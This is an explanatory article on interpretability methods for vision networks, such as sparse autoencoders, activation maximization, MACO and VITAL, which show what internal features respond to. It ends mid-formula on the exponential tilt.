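# Using synthetic images and patches to map what a vision network's concepts respond to

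## Background: activations, concepts and two meanings of "input region"

A vision network is a program that turns the pixels of an image into a result, such as the label "dog" or a list of numbers for matching the image with a caption. Along the way, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers. Some of these rise when the image contains an edge at a certain angle, others when it contains fur, a face or a kitchen. These responses form during training, and no one designs or labels them. To learn what one of the numbers detects, researchers search a collection of photographs or synthesize new images to find ones that make it high, then compare them with images that leave it low.

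"Concept" is the usual word for whatever such a detector responds to, and it need not match any human word. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes units that become active where fine detail lies on one side and smooth, blurry texture on the other. The pattern helps find the outline of an object against an out-of-focus background, but few people would have thought to look for it.

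### From pixels to activation patterns

A colour image enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue, so an image of 224 × 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers.

A convolutional network processes this list with small grids of weights called kernels. It lays a kernel over one corner of the image, multiplies each number underneath by the matching weight, adds up the products and, in most designs, replaces a negative total with zero. Then it shifts the kernel and repeats these steps with the same weights until it has covered the image. The totals form a grid called the activation map, which has high values wherever the kernel's pattern occurs. *An Introduction to Convolutional Neural Networks* (2015) gives the example of a kernel that covers 6 × 6 pixels of a colour image and has 108 weights.

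Each number in the map is a unit, and the units that share a kernel make up a channel. *Feature Visualization* (2017) uses layer[x, y, z] for the unit at position x, y of channel z and layer[:, :, z] for the whole channel.

The kernels of the next layer run over the stacked maps of the first, so they detect arrangements of simpler patterns. The best-studied case is InceptionV1, an image classifier that Google researchers trained on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.3 million photographs in a thousand classes. *A guided tour of the first five layers of InceptionV1* describes how those layers build detectors for boundaries, curves, eyes and very small heads from raw pixels. In a later layer, Olah's group found a car detector whose weights favour windows in the upper part of the area it covers and wheels in the lower part.

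*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced the vision transformer, which begins by cutting the image into squares. With squares of 16 × 16 pixels, a 224 × 224 image yields 14 × 14 = 196 of them. The network flattens each square into a list of numbers, turns the list into a vector with a learned linear map, and adds a second learned vector that marks the square's position. One extra vector, the class token, belongs to no square and collects information for the final label. In each layer, every vector first takes in a weighted mixture of information from all the vectors through self-attention, and then a small network transforms each vector separately. The vector that represents one square at a given layer is called a patch token, and each of its entries is a unit.

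A convolution combines only neighbouring positions, so the part of the picture that can influence a unit grows with depth. Self-attention connects every square with every other from the first layer on, so a patch token from the middle of the network may carry a lot of information from outside its own square. *Beyond Semantics* (2026) therefore sorts the detectors in CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained to match images with captions, by whether they carry local information or the context of the whole image.

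For a given image, a layer's activation pattern is the list of values its units take. If the layer has n units, the pattern is a point in an n-dimensional space with one axis per unit. A direction in this space corresponds to a weighted sum of the units' values. A single unit is the special case in which one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

Early evidence was mixed on whether single units are special in any other way. Szegedy and colleagues had found random directions about as meaningful as single units, while Bau, Zhou and colleagues found single units interpretable more often than random directions. *Feature Visualization* reports an experience between the two, in which random directions often made sense, but less often than single units.

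### Units with mixed responses

Unit 55 of layer 4e in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Synthetic images for the unit show a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and gleaming car fronts as separate things, so Olah and colleagues reject the explanation that it responds to a shared property such as shiny roundness. Such a unit is called polysemantic, whereas a pure unit responds to only one thing. Both kinds can occur in the same layer, and *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) suggests that the most frequent or important features may get their own units while the rest share.

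*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) gives superposition as a leading explanation for the mixing. In superposition, a network represents more concepts than it has units by giving each concept a direction that runs across several units. For example, suppose a layer has two units, and dogs produce the pattern (1, 0), boats (0, 1) and cars (1, 1). A later layer can recover any of the three concepts from the pair of values, even though the first unit is active for both dogs and cars. However, a picture with both a dog and a boat also gives (1, 1), the pattern for a car. This ambiguity matters little if dogs and boats rarely appear together. Large layers can represent many more concepts this way, because a space of n dimensions has only n mutually perpendicular directions but exponentially many that are nearly perpendicular.

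In InceptionV1, the car detector with the windows and wheels is pure, but the next layer has no equally pure car detector. Instead, that layer spreads the car signal over a number of units that mainly detect dogs. This suggests that the mixing did not come from difficulty in separating cars from dogs, because the earlier layer had already separated them.

Newer networks have mixed units too. In *DUNE*, Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues (2026) studied DINOv2, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They reasoned that if one unit is active for both dogs and violins, the two kinds of image should activate it through different inputs from the previous layer. For each of the image positions that activated a unit most, they computed how much every unit in the previous layer had contributed (its activation times the connecting weight) and grouped the positions by these contributions.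 They then split the unit into subunits, one per group, whose weights sum to the original weights, so their values always sum to the original value. On a measure of how well a single concept label predicts activation across a whole image set, the original units scored 10.5 and the subunits 34.1. This is good evidence that many of the units combined separable detectors.

### How a sparse autoencoder separates the mixture

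The more common remedy is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that researchers train on the activation patterns of the first. It has two halves. The encoder computes a long list of new numbers from a pattern h, each of them a weighted sum of the units plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. These numbers are the activations of the SAE features. The decoder attaches one fixed vector to each feature, multiplies it by the feature's activation and adds everything up, which gives an approximate copy of h. With z for the list of feature activations and ĥ for the copy, training minimizes

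‖ĥ − h‖² + λ · (sum of the entries of z).

The first term rewards an accurate copy, the second rewards low total activation, and λ sets the balance between them.

The dog, boat and car layer, with units u₁ and u₂, is small enough to solve by hand. We can use three features: u₁ − u₂ for dogs, u₂ − u₁ for boats and u₁ + u₂ − 1 for cars, each set to zero where the result is negative. The pattern (1, 0) then activates only the dog feature, (0, 1) only the boat feature and (1, 1) only the car feature. A decoder with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) restores every pattern exactly. An SAE could also omit the car feature and describe a car as a dog plus a boat. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but the total activation would be 2 instead of 1, which the second term of the formula penalizes. An SAE cannot restore a distinction that the layer has lost, so a dog next to a boat still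 comes out as a car, because both give the two units the same values.

Real SAEs are much larger. Lim, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation*, trained one on a CLIP vision transformer with 196 patch tokens and a class token per image. The SAE reads one token of 768 numbers at a time and expresses it through 49,152 features, 64 times the number of units. One feature responded to hens and another to the printed word MILK. A large group of features were rarely and only weakly active, and many of these made no sense to the researchers. What features detect also depends on the layer. In the 24-layer CLIP network of *VisualScratchpad* (2026), features in early layers detect colours and simple textures, those in middle layers detect objects, and those in late layers detect scenes.

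*Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2024) tested whether people find features clearer than units. The 481 participants had to recognize the common pattern in the images that most strongly activated a detector, then pick it out in new images. They did better with directions from SAEs and related methods than with single units in both of the convolutional networks used, and the difference was larger in the deeper layers.

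The copy is never perfect, though, and its errors can reduce the network's accuracy. When Bağcı and colleagues replaced DINOv2's activations with SAE copies, accuracy on ImageNet fell from 84.3 per cent to between 77.6 and 82.9 for six of the seven SAE variants. The seventh kept almost all of the accuracy, but the images that most activated its features had less in common than the images that most activated the raw units. An SAE feature is therefore a detector fitted to the network, and its relation to the network's own computation needs to be checked case by case.

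### Score, region and level set

Units, directions and SAE features each assign an image x a number, the concept score s(x). This score is the weighted sum for a direction and the feature's activation for an SAE feature.

Channels and patch tokens yield a value at every position, so researchers have to choose how to combine these values into one number per image. Lim and colleagues average over the patches to choose example images for a feature, and count the patches above a small threshold to measure how much of an image the feature covers. These two measures can rank images differently. If one image has a single patch at 10 and another has ten patches at 0.5, with all other patches at zero, the average ranks the first image higher, while the count ranks the second higher.

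Given a score s(x), the concept region is the set of all images whose score exceeds a chosen threshold m. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, write it as {x : s(x) > m} and warn that it is sensitive to the choice of m. When a concept is rare, most of the photographs above the threshold are only just above it, so a small change in m can replace many of the examples and make the detector seem to detect a different concept. The region also contains far more than photographs, because it is part of the space of all possible images, most of which look like static. An unconstrained search for a high score (activation maximization) tends to produce noisy patterns that no camera would record.

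A level set is the set of all images with the same score. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, a level set typically has 150,527, so there are a great many ways to change an image without changing its score. A single score also gives limited information about a network, since some concepts may need several directions together to represent them.

"Input region" can refer to this set of whole images, but it can also mean an area within one image. Consider an SAE feature for dogs' noses and a photograph of a dog on a lawn. The concept region contains every image that activates the feature strongly enough, including close-ups, distant dogs and perhaps a wet black pebble. The area is the few squares of this one photograph that activate the feature, which could be on the nose or the grass. *Feature Visualization* makes the same distinction between generating examples of what a network responds to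 and attribution, which studies which part of an example is responsible for the response. It notes that the literature had used the name of one for the other.

The two kinds of region do not always correspond. If the area that activated the feature is shown alone on an empty background, the new image may fall outside the concept region, because the surroundings had contributed to the score. In a transformer, even the square with the highest activation can be far from the effective receptive field, the parts of the image that drive the activation. *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2025) reports features with this mismatch.

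### A unit with two discs

An image of two pixels makes the first meaning easy to draw, because every possible image is then a point x in a plane. Let a unit have the score

s(x) = max(1 − distance to a, 0.8 − distance to b, 0),

with a = (0, 0) and b = (1.5, 0). The score has two peaks, of height 1 at a and 0.8 at b, and slopes down evenly around each until it reaches zero. One may think of a as the ideal cat face and b as the ideal car front.

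| Threshold | Radius around a | Radius around b | Concept region |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | none | one disc |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | two separate discs |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.7 | one connected shape |

The discs meet when their radii add up to the distance between the centres, 1.5. At threshold m the radii are 1 − m and 0.8 − m, so the discs meet at m = 0.15 and merge below that value. A researcher will describe the same unit as a pure cat detector at a threshold of 0.9, as a detector for two unrelated things at 0.5, and as a single broad concept with cats at one end and cars at the other at 0.1. The level set at 0.5 is a pair of circles, and moving along either circle changes the image but not the score. The midpoint between the two peaks, (0.75, 0), scores only 0.25, so averaging the peaks does not give a typical member.

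A search that always moves in the direction in which the score rises fastest can end at either peak, depending on where it starts. From (0.6, 0), the score is 0.4 and rises to the left, so the search ends at a. From (1, 0), the score is 0.3 and rises to the right, so the search ends at b. On the line between the peaks, the boundary between these two outcomes is at (0.85, 0). A search that starts at (3, 3), where the score is zero all around, cannot move. Each successful search returns one peak and no sign that another exists, so a researcher who runs a single search from (0.6, 0) will get a clear picture of a cat but won't learn that cars also raise the score.

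## Finding the image that excites a concept most

A person can see on paper which way the score rises for two pixels, but a computer has to calculate the direction for an image of 150,528 numbers. This takes little compute because every operation in a vision network has a known derivative. Training also uses these derivatives to calculate how the error would change with each weight, then adjusts the weights. Activation maximization keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the image instead.

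### The basic search

Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, trace the method to work by Erhan and colleagues in 2009. Its simplest form has five steps:

1. Fill an image x with random values.
2. Run the network and record the concept score s(x).
3. Calculate the gradient ∂s/∂x. It has one entry for every colour value of every pixel, which gives the rate at which the score rises when that value increases slightly.
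4. Replace x with x + η · ∂s/∂x, where η is a small step size.
5. Return to step 2, and stop after a set number of rounds.

A simple unit might compute s = 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels. At (0.5, 0.3), the score is 0.7 and the gradient is (2, −1). Adding η = 0.1 times the gradient gives the next image, (0.7, 0.2), which scores 1.2. If pixel values must stay between 0 and 1, the search ends at (1, 0) with a score of 2. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the image, so the program recalculates it each round. Zhu and Cangelosi ran 1,000 rounds, and *Feature Visualization* used 2,560.

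The same search works for a unit, a channel's average, a direction, an SAE feature or a class. For a class, researchers usually maximize the logit, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities. Suppose a network has only two classes and both have a logit of 2, so each has a probability of 0.5. Lowering the second logit to −2 raises the first class's probability to 0.98, even though its own logit is still 2. A search that maximizes probability can therefore succeed just by removing signs of the other classes. *Feature Visualization* reports that maximizing logits produces better-looking images but leaves open whether this is the reason.

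### Why the result looks like static

An unconstrained search produces noisy, high-frequency images, meaning that colour and brightness jump from each pixel to the next. Choosing the step size carefully does not help.

One reason for this noise is the number of pixels. Suppose the score changes at a rate of 0.01 with each of the 150,528 colour values, upwards for some and downwards for others. Shifting every value by 0.01 in its favourable direction is invisible to a person, but it raises the score by 150,528 × 0.01 × 0.01, or about 15. Drawing a clear shape that changes 1,000 of the values by 0.5 raises it by only 5. The search follows the steepest path, which consists of tiny changes everywhere. Adversarial examples, images altered slightly to mislead a network, exploit the same weakness. Adversarially trained networks, which have learned to resist such alterations, produce less of this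 noise.

The network's architecture also adds a pattern to the gradient. Many convolutional networks shrink their activation maps by max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block. When the gradient is passed back from the score to the pixels, the position that held this value receives all of it and its neighbours receive zero, which creates a checkerboard texture. Average-pooling, which replaces the block with its mean, spreads the gradient evenly. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) followed the gradient back through ResNet50, a 50-layer convolutional network. The gradient's high-frequency content jumped at every max-pooling step between blocks of layers, and an untrained copy of the network showed a similar trend. Average-pooling in the same places produced clearly less high-frequency content. Part of the static therefore comes from the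 architecture and carries no information about the concept.

Noise images still belong to the concept region but illustrate it poorly. Every remedy steers the search towards other images in the region and adds an image prior, which is an assumption about what images look like.

### Shifts, waves and variety

Early remedies penalized fine detail directly by maximizing s(x) − λR(x), where R(x) is large for unnatural images and λ sets its weight. A common choice for R is total variation, which sums the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods also weaken real edges, which is a serious problem when the unit being studied detects edges.

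In 2015, Mordvintsev and colleagues at Google introduced random shifts of the image before each step. If a row of pixels alternates between +1 and −1, and the weights in a weighted sum alternate in the same way, every product is positive when the two line up and negative after a shift by one pixel. The average over the two positions is zero, so the search gains nothing from the pattern. A shape twenty pixels wide still overlaps itself after the shift and keeps most of its score. *Feature Visualization* shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, scaled it by up to 5 per cent, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

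That article combined these changes with a search in Fourier space. Any image is a sum of waves, which are striped patterns of various widths and angles. The Fourier transform gives each wave's magnitude (how strong its stripes are) and phase (where they lie). The search adjusts these values instead of the pixels. Because broad waves carry most of the energy in photographs, the search also rescales the values so that fine waves grow slowly.

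The rescaling gives each wave in the image an amplitude of w · z, where w is a fixed weight and z is the number that the search adjusts. By the chain rule, the gradient for z is w times the gradient for the amplitude. Changing z then changes the amplitude by w times as much, so one step of plain gradient ascent moves the amplitude w² times as far as it would without rescaling. If w is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, the fine wave grows a hundred times more slowly under the same amplitude gradient.

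Fine waves can still build up if the gradient keeps pointing towards them. The rescaling changes only the search's path, not the peaks of the score, but a different path can lead to a different peak. *Feature Visualization* could not determine whether its images looked better because the search got further or because it ended somewhere else.

This recipe is still in use. *SALVE* (2025) visualizes SAE features by starting from noise and applying a total variation penalty and random transformations. *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026) searches in Fourier space for the same purpose. The resulting images depend on the architecture as well as the concept. For the class "ladybug", Zhu and Cangelosi obtained red-and-black spots from all four networks they tested. However, MobileNet, a small convolutional network, tended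 to produce clusters of repeated insects, and the vision transformer produced shapes without clear borders.

A single search still finds a single peak. To find several, *Feature Visualization* optimized a group of images together and subtracted a penalty for similarity. For each image, the program multiplies the activations of channels i and j at every position and adds up the products:

G(i, j) = Σ over x, y of layer[x, y, i] · layer[x, y, j].

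The table G records which patterns occur together, regardless of where they are in the picture. The penalty is the cosine similarity between the tables of each pair of images, which is 1 when the two tables' entries have the same proportions.

For unit 143 of layer 4a in InceptionV1, an ordinary search produced eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. A group of images produced with a penalty for similarity included some without eyes and one with upward curves, which suggested that it detected fur texture instead. Photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, including one of a spoon with a fur-like colour and texture. The penalty can also mislead, because it may add unrelated details, such as eyes, to make the images differ.

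### Image generators as priors

Hand-written rules capture only a little of what makes a picture look natural. Nguyen, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks*, used a generator network instead. It had learned to reconstruct photographs from the activation pattern of a late layer in CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier. The generator G turns a list of numbers y, called a code, into an image G(y), and the search maximizes

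s(G(y)) − λ‖y‖.

The gradient runs back from the score through the studied network, the image and the generator to the code. Both networks stay fixed, and only the code changes. The search can now reach only images that the generator can produce. Nguyen and colleagues also kept each entry of the code within its usual range for real photographs.

The results looked far more like photographs than earlier ones, and they sometimes added information to the labels people had given units. In a network that classifies scenes, people had labelled one unit as a detector of television screens, but its synthetic images also showed people on television. The same generator worked well for a scene classifier with an architecture close to CaffeNet's, but the images got worse as the architecture became less similar. It also produced poor images of human and animal faces when the target was a unit inside the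 network. Nguyen and colleagues found no correlation between how strongly an image activated its unit and how recognizable it was.

*DEXTER* (2025) applies the idea to Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text. It keeps the generator fixed and searches for a text prompt whose image activates chosen units. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt cannot express everything in an image, so the search may miss what the unit detects. They use the unit to guide a diffusion model without going through text, and they aim for typical images rather than the one that activates the unit most.

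### Fixing the magnitudes: MACO

Generators became attractive partly because the older method failed on newer networks. In *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023) made Fourier-space images for all 1,000 ImageNet classes in a vision transformer and averaged their spectra. The images had much more energy at high spatial frequencies than photographs do. Images made for older networks such as VGG had not shown this excess.

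Their method, MACO, removes the search's control over energy altogether. It first averages the magnitude r of every wave over a large set of photographs. The image is then

x = F⁻¹(r · e^(iφ)),

where F⁻¹ turns a list of waves back into pixels and φ is the list of phases. The search starts from random phases and changes only these, so it can slide the stripes of each wave but cannot strengthen or weaken them. The choice rests on experiments in which people's recognition of objects depended on phase far more than on magnitude. Two random changes replace the dozen or so of the older recipe: a crop, which covers a quarter of the image on average, and a little added noise. The program also adds up the size of the gradient at each pixel over the whole search and uses the total as a transparency mask, which hides areas that had little effect.

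Fel and colleagues tested the images on networks that had not been used to make them. VGG16 recognized the intended class in 90 per cent of the MACO images made for one ResNet, compared with 20 per cent of the Fourier images. For a vision transformer, the figures were 50 and 30 per cent. In an experiment with 174 people, MACO images also helped participants predict which inputs a network would respond to, but Fourier images gave no significant advantage over having no images.

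However, realism lowered the score: the full MACO method reached an average logit of 5.1 on one transformer. When the researchers removed the mask, the crops and the noise, the logit rose to 11.7 and the images looked less like photographs. A MACO image is therefore the best that the search found under its restrictions, and a stronger image may exist outside them. The fixed magnitudes can also hide a concept. If a unit detects a fine mesh, its ideal image needs more energy in the fine waves than an average photograph has, and MACO cannot produce such an image. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that an informative image may have to depart from the natural spectrum. MACO remains in use, for example in *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025), which uses it to picture the units that contributed to a network's decision.

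### Matching real activations: VITAL

All of these methods maximize a score while constraining the image. *VITAL* (Görgün, Schiele and Fischer, 2025) instead builds an image whose activations in earlier layers have the same distribution as those of real images that the target responds to.

The method first collects 50 reference images. For a class, these are random training photographs of that class. For a unit or channel inside the network, the method cuts the training photographs into patches, enlarges them, and keeps the 50 that activate that unit or channel most strongly, with no more than one from each photograph.

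The next step, sort-matching, compares the synthetic image with the references one channel at a time. Suppose that a channel has the values (0.2, 0.9, 0.5) at three positions of the synthetic image and the values (4, 1, 2) in a reference image. The sorted reference values are 1, 2 and 4. The smallest synthetic value, 0.2, receives the smallest reference value as its target, the middle value receives the middle one and the largest receives the largest. The targets are therefore (1, 4, 2), in the order of the synthetic image's positions. The error is the mean squared difference:

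((0.2 − 1)² + (0.9 − 4)² + (0.5 − 2)²) / 3 = (0.64 + 9.61 + 2.25) / 3 ≈ 4.17.

The gradient of this error with respect to the pixels shows how to change the image. With several references, the method sorts the values of each one and averages them rank by rank. A second reference of (3, 3, 0) would give the sorted list 0, 3, 3, and the two lists would average to 0.5, 2.5, 3.5. The method repeats the comparison for all channels in about five layers and adds up the errors. It also applies random shifts, mild penalties on noise and a transparency mask like MACO's.

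Sort-matching discourages the repeated eyes and beaks that fill many older images. In activation maximization, every extra eye can raise a channel's average, but in sort-matching, extra eyes increase the error if the references have high values at only a few positions. The comparison ignores where those values are, so an image can match the references in how much eye it contains without placing the eyes correctly in a face. Görgün and colleagues report this kind of failure in their image of a Persian cat, which has an unrealistic structure. People also found complex objects such as ambulances and vacuum cleaners hard to interpret.

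#### Relevance weighting

Matching all activations would also copy things that merely accompany a concept. If most patches with an animal's ear also show grass, the channels for grass will be active in the references, and the synthetic image will contain grass. For units inside the network, VITAL therefore multiplies each activation by its relevance to the target before matching. It calculates relevance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which starts from the target's activation and divides it among the inputs that contributed, layer by layer. In one example with an ear detector, one earlier channel was active on the ears and another on the background, but only the ears had high relevance.

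When the target is a whole class, the weighting can make the image harder to recognize than it would be without it. The weighted image for "agaric", a kind of mushroom, showed mainly the cap and the colour of the spores. Görgün and colleagues treat this as a choice between a readable image and one more faithful to the network's reasoning, and they leave the weighting out of their standard class images.

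#### Comparison with MACO and DeepInversion

They made images for ImageNet classes using three convolutional networks and two vision transformers, and used CLIP to classify them. The table shows the percentage of images for which CLIP's first choice was correct. The first column of figures is for photographs that the studied network had classified correctly. The table also includes results on two of the networks for DeepInversion, an earlier method that raises a class score while matching summary statistics of the network's activations.

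| Network | Photographs | MACO | DeepInversion | VITAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 69.1 | 12.9 | 29.9 | 66.6 |
| ConvNeXt (convolutional) | 65.7 | 7.2 | – | 63.5 |
| DenseNet121 (convolutional) | 70.6 | 9.3 | 10.0 | 58.7 |
| ViT-L-16 (transformer) | 64.8 | 3.9 | – | 68.2 |
| ViT-L-32 (transformer) | 65.8 | 17.5 | – | 56.0 |

For three of the five networks, CLIP recognized VITAL's images about as often as photographs. The studied networks classified between 89.6 and nearly 100 per cent of VITAL's images as intended, compared with 9.2 to 66.1 per cent of MACO's. DeepInversion reached 100 per cent on both networks it was tested on. Its images were also closer to photographs than VITAL's by FID, a common measure that compares the statistics of two sets of images. On ResNet50, the FID was 36 for DeepInversion, 59 for VITAL and 361 for MACO.

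VITAL's advantage over MACO is large, but VITAL starts with 50 pictures of the very class that CLIP later has to identify, while MACO starts with one average spectrum for all photographs. CLIP's answers measure how recognizable an image is, not how much of it the studied network contributed.

In a more direct test of the network, Görgün and colleagues compared how strongly 90 units inside ResNet50 responded to synthetic images and to the 50 photographs that activated each unit most. On their measure, 0.5 is a tie and a higher score favours the synthetic images. VITAL scored 0.56, the Fourier method 0.31 and MACO 0.26. The Fourier method and MACO try to maximize activation, but their images usually did worse than the photographs, probably because of the methods' restrictions. VITAL, which never maximizes activation, did slightly better than the photographs.

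#### The user study

Fifty-eight people took part in the main study, which had three tasks:

- **Rating against a word:** Participants saw a class name and rated from 1 to 5 how well each method's image matched it, for ten classes.
- **Rating against photographs:** They saw patches that strongly activated a unit inside the network and rated how well the images from VITAL and MACO matched them, for ten units.
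- **Free description:** They saw an image without any hint and described it in a word or short phrase. A language model then measured how close the description was to the true class name.

In both rating tasks, VITAL received about ten times as many high ratings (4 or 5) as its competitors. In the free descriptions, its median similarity was more than 0.2 higher than theirs. The similarity score that 95 per cent of descriptions exceeded was about 0.5 for VITAL and about 0.25 for the other methods.

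The free descriptions are the strongest of these results, because the first task reveals the answer and the second favours VITAL by design. VITAL builds its images to resemble strongly activating patches, and participants in the second task judged how closely the images resembled such patches, so a method that simply copied the reference patches would do very well.

A second study, with 42 people, came closer to testing understanding. Participants saw the same photograph twice, with different parts covered, and guessed which version activated the unit more. For nine units inside ResNet50, they were right in 95.2 per cent of cases with VITAL's images, 88.9 per cent with MACO's and 87.3 per cent with Fourier images. For four class units, VITAL and DeepInversion both reached 100 per cent, MACO 92.9 and Fourier 90.5. These gaps are much smaller than those in the ratings and come from only 13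 units. VITAL's images are clearly easier to read, but they improve people's predictions of the network only modestly. Earlier prediction experiments had found synthetic images less helpful than photographs.

#### Units with several kinds of input

VITAL can also separate the different things a mixed unit responds to. It groups 1,000 patches by similarity and makes one image per group. For channel 485 of a ResNet50, MACO's single image blended unrelated things, while VITAL made one image of a burrito and another of a dog's body. In the two-disc example, this corresponds to starting one search near each peak. This method works only for peaks that the photographs cover, whereas the older diversity term can in principle find one that no photograph shows.

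### A concept that the photographs left unclear

Szokalski and Modrzejewski (2026), in *Deep Dreams Are Made of This*, give an example from inside Stable Diffusion of what a synthetic image adds when real images can supply the references. Stable Diffusion generates a picture by starting from noise and removing some of it at each of many time steps. They used a version fine-tuned on pictures in 50 artistic styles, and SAE features that other researchers had trained on one of its layers.

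A feature can behave differently early and late in this process, so the researchers first found up to three time steps at which it was most often among the 20 most active features. They then generated a starting image while artificially strengthening the feature, a procedure called steering, and ran 100 steps of gradient ascent from that image. Gradient ascent changed the compressed form in which Stable Diffusion stores an image, and extra terms in the objective kept its values in the usual range.

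For feature 9984, the example images from the training set shared no object or texture. The synthetic images showed delicate coloured strokes running from the top left to the bottom right, at all the chosen time steps and from different random starts. After seeing these, Szokalski and Modrzejewski recognised the same diagonal arrangement in the example images and named the feature "diagonal composition". The synthetic images activated it at up to 10.6, compared with a maximum of 3 to 4 in normal operation.

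The diagonal strokes for feature 9984 must have arisen during the search, because the steered pictures it started from had no consistent diagonal. This needed checking because the search depended heavily on its starting picture. Every test that started from random noise ended in static. In one trial of the steering settings, a house-like shape appeared for one channel and also for unrelated channels with the same random seed, so it had nothing to do with any of them. For another feature, which responds to human figures, the result at one time step was little more than the plain starting picture.

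The high activation is weaker evidence than it looks, because an ordinary channel in the same layer reached 14.3, far above its normal 3 to 5, with an image that was a jumble of animal eyes, noses, paws and feathers. The researchers also named feature 9984 from their own reading of the pictures. They could test the name by mirroring the example images. If the feature detects this particular diagonal, its activation should fall when the composition runs from the top right to the bottom left. Until someone runs such a test, "diagonal composition" is a good hypothesis that the example images alone would probably not have suggested.

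The settings also affect the resulting image. With weak restrictions, feature 14 produced a muddy texture that resembled a crowd. With stronger ones, it produced cables, which also appeared in the feature's example images. Szokalski and Modrzejewski take this as a sign that the restrictions helped the search escape a poor local maximum. That is plausible, but they chose their settings by looking at the results, which favours pictures that make sense to people.

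### Separating the network from the prior

Any detail of a synthetic image may come from the network or from the prior. One way to tell them apart is to keep the method fixed and change the target. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2*, did this with a model that predicts brain activity from a vision network's activations. They synthesized images for seven regions of the visual system, using identical settings for each. From V1, the first visual area, to V4, the patterns in the images became larger and more complex. The settings cannot explain these differences because they were the same for every image, but they may explain what all the images share. The image for a region that specializes in faces produced a predicted response about four times that of a face photograph, so even an image that shows the correct feature can exaggerate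 it.

Nguyen and colleagues kept the same generator but trained three new classifiers, each on 1,000 ordinary classes and 1,000 classes of altered photographs. They cut the altered photographs into quarters and rearranged the pieces for the first classifier, swapped the colour channels for the second, and blurred the photographs for the third. The images generated for the altered classes showed cut-up objects, swapped colours and washed-out detail, while those for the ordinary classes often looked normal. These differences must have come from the classifiers, because the generator had learned only from normal photographs.

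They also examined why some classes gave only patches of texture. Only 2 per cent of the training photographs for "school bus" showed the bus in a standard full view. When they moved such photographs into a separate class and trained a new network, the search produced whole buses with wheels and windows. The structure had been missing because of the training data, not the generator. These experiments show that a strong prior does not erase broad properties such as colour, sharpness and layout. They do not establish whether it adds or removes smaller details, though the poorly drawn faces suggest that it can remove them.

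The reverse test keeps the network fixed and changes the prior. Görgün and colleagues mixed pictures from other classes into VITAL's references for ResNet50. With 20 such pictures, the share of generated images that CLIP recognized fell from 66.6 to 47.3 per cent, but ResNet50 still put 99.9 per cent in the intended class. The references changed what a viewer sees with little effect on ResNet50's classifications, so a high recognition rate by the studied network cannot show that the network relies on an image's visible details.

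The most direct way to check whether a unit responds to a detail in a synthetic image is to alter the detail and run the network again. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that if a synthetic image for "lawn mower" contains grass, we can be more confident that the unit has learned to use grass. But their generator could have added the grass only because it learned from ImageNet photographs, in which mowers often stand on lawns. Replacing the grass with pavement and measuring the score again would show whether the grass raises the unit's score for that image.

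## Finding typical images of a concept

The image that raises a score most can misrepresent the images that usually raise it. Zhou and colleagues show this with an SAE feature from DINOv3, a vision network that learned from images without labels. They generated images for the feature at several levels of activation. At low levels, the images mostly showed court-like green surfaces with line markings, often without a ball. At high levels, they consistently contained a prominent tennis ball, while the surroundings varied more. Someone who saw only the high-activation images would call the feature "tennis ball" and not realize that it also responds to court-like surfaces.

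The most probable image of a distribution can be very unlike a typical one. Suppose a program fills the 150,528 colour values of an image with independent random numbers from a bell curve centred on medium grey. Uniform grey is the most probable image, because grey is the most probable value for each number, but the program practically never produces anything like it. If the standard deviation is 1, nearly all its images lie about √150,528 ≈ 388 away from uniform grey. The chance that an image lies within half that distance of uniform grey is below exp(−21,168), by a bound that Zhou and colleagues derive.

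An image that maximizes s(x) − λR(x), the penalized score from activation maximization, is the most probable image under a distribution proportional to exp(s(x) − λR(x)), so it may be as unrepresentative as the grey image. Zhou and colleagues propose describing a concept by a distribution of images instead. They look for the distribution q that is closest to the distribution p of natural images while its images reach a required average score m.

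### Measuring the distance from natural images

They measure closeness by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each image, we divide its probability under q by its probability under p and take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms over images drawn from q:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) · log(q(x) / p(x)).

For example, suppose cat photographs make up 1 per cent of p, and q contains only cat photographs, in the same relative proportions as in p. Each of these photographs is then 100 times as common under q as under p, so the divergence is log 100 ≈ 4.6. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and infinite when q contains images that never occur under p. Swapping q and p generally gives a different value.

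### A threshold or a tilt

The usual way to select images for a concept is to impose a hard constraint that every image must score above a threshold. The distribution closest to the natural image distribution p under this constraint keeps the images above the threshold in their natural proportions and drops all others. Its KL divergence from p is −log P, where P is the share of natural images above the threshold.

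Zhou and colleagues use a soft constraint, which only the average score has to meet. The closest distribution is then the exponential tilt

q(x) = p(x) · exp(βs(x)) / Z.

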